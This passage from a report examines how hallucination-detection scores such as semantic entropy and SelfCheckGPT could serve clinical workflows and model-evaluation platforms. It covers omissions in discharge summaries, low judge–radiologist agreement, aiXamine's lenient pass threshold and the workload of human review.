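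*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". It cites the 2024 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, in which the closest thing to medicine was a set of biomedical research questions. It cites no test on patients' records or in a clinic, so the statement is a proposal.

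Clinical documents also contain omissions, which these scores handle badly. Artsi and colleagues describe a study of 100 emergency visits in which 42% of GPT-4's discharge summaries contained hallucinations and 47% left out clinically relevant information, such as a heart murmur. SelfCheckGPT scores only the sentences in a text, so it can't flag a missing finding. Comparing whole summaries could reveal the omission only if some samples mentioned the murmur and others didn't.

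A prompted judge may also have trouble with medical language. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* asked six language models to detect hallucinations in summaries and compared their ratings with those of radiologists. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the model and prompt, which the study calls rather low. The judges missed some hallucinations and reported some that weren't there. A detailed description of the rating scale improved agreement for three models and reduced it for the other three. The judges rated summaries rather than comparing repeated samples, so these figures are not error rates for semantic entropy, but they are a reason to test a judge on clinical text before using it to form clusters.

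Much of the medical literature on the subject is discussion. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of work on detection, mitigation and governance, included 21 sources. Five were empirical studies or model evaluations, and the other 16 were reviews, conceptual papers and expert opinion.

### Evaluation platforms and human review

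Some organisations use these scores to compare models instead of checking individual answers. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform at the Qatar Computing Research Institute that runs more than 40 safety and security tests and has assessed over 50 models. One test is a modified SelfCheckGPT, in which the model writes 238 biographies. A biography passes immediately if it admits a lack of information. Otherwise, the program splits it into factual statements, generates ten more biographies of the same person and asks a judge whether each one supports each statement.

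The pass mark is very low. A statement counts as supported if two of the ten samples agree with it, and the biography passes if at least 20% of its statements are supported. A biography with ten statements can therefore pass with four "yes" replies out of 100, two for each of two statements. The prompted version of SelfCheckGPT would give such a biography an average score of 0.96, where 1 means no support at all. A high score on this test therefore doesn't mean that a model's biographies are mostly consistent or true. Deniz and colleagues call the threshold a practical heuristic that may need adjusting. They also acknowledge that the test misses errors that recur in every sample, so they include separate tests with known answers.

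A hospital or company would more likely use a score to decide which answers a person should check. Artsi and colleagues suggest that when a system's confidence falls below a set threshold, it should withhold the answer, search for evidence or send the case to a clinician, and that hospitals should audit the results afterwards. In September 2025, they wrote that clinical use of language models consisted of supervised pilots, that the results came largely from vendors, and that large independent evaluations were still limited.

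There is little evidence on how much work this creates. The experiments on code, images and languages measured how well a score ranks answers, not how long people took to check the flagged ones. Chejarla's results allow a rough estimate for trivia and other short questions. If a person spent two minutes on each of the roughly 300 answers per 1,000 that weren't unanimous, checking would take about ten hours, compared with 33 for all 1,000, although some repeated errors would be missed. Clinical cases would take longer to check, and the share of flagged answers could be quite different.

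The saving is useful only if reviewers notice the errors in the output they are shown. Artsi and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone reached about 90% accuracy on the test cases, yet the 50 physicians did not diagnose significantly better or faster with its help than without it. The trial didn't involve uncertainty scores, but it suggests that giving people accurate output doesn't guarantee better decisions. To find out whether a warning about conflicting samples helps, researchers would have to compare reviewers who see it with reviewers who don't.
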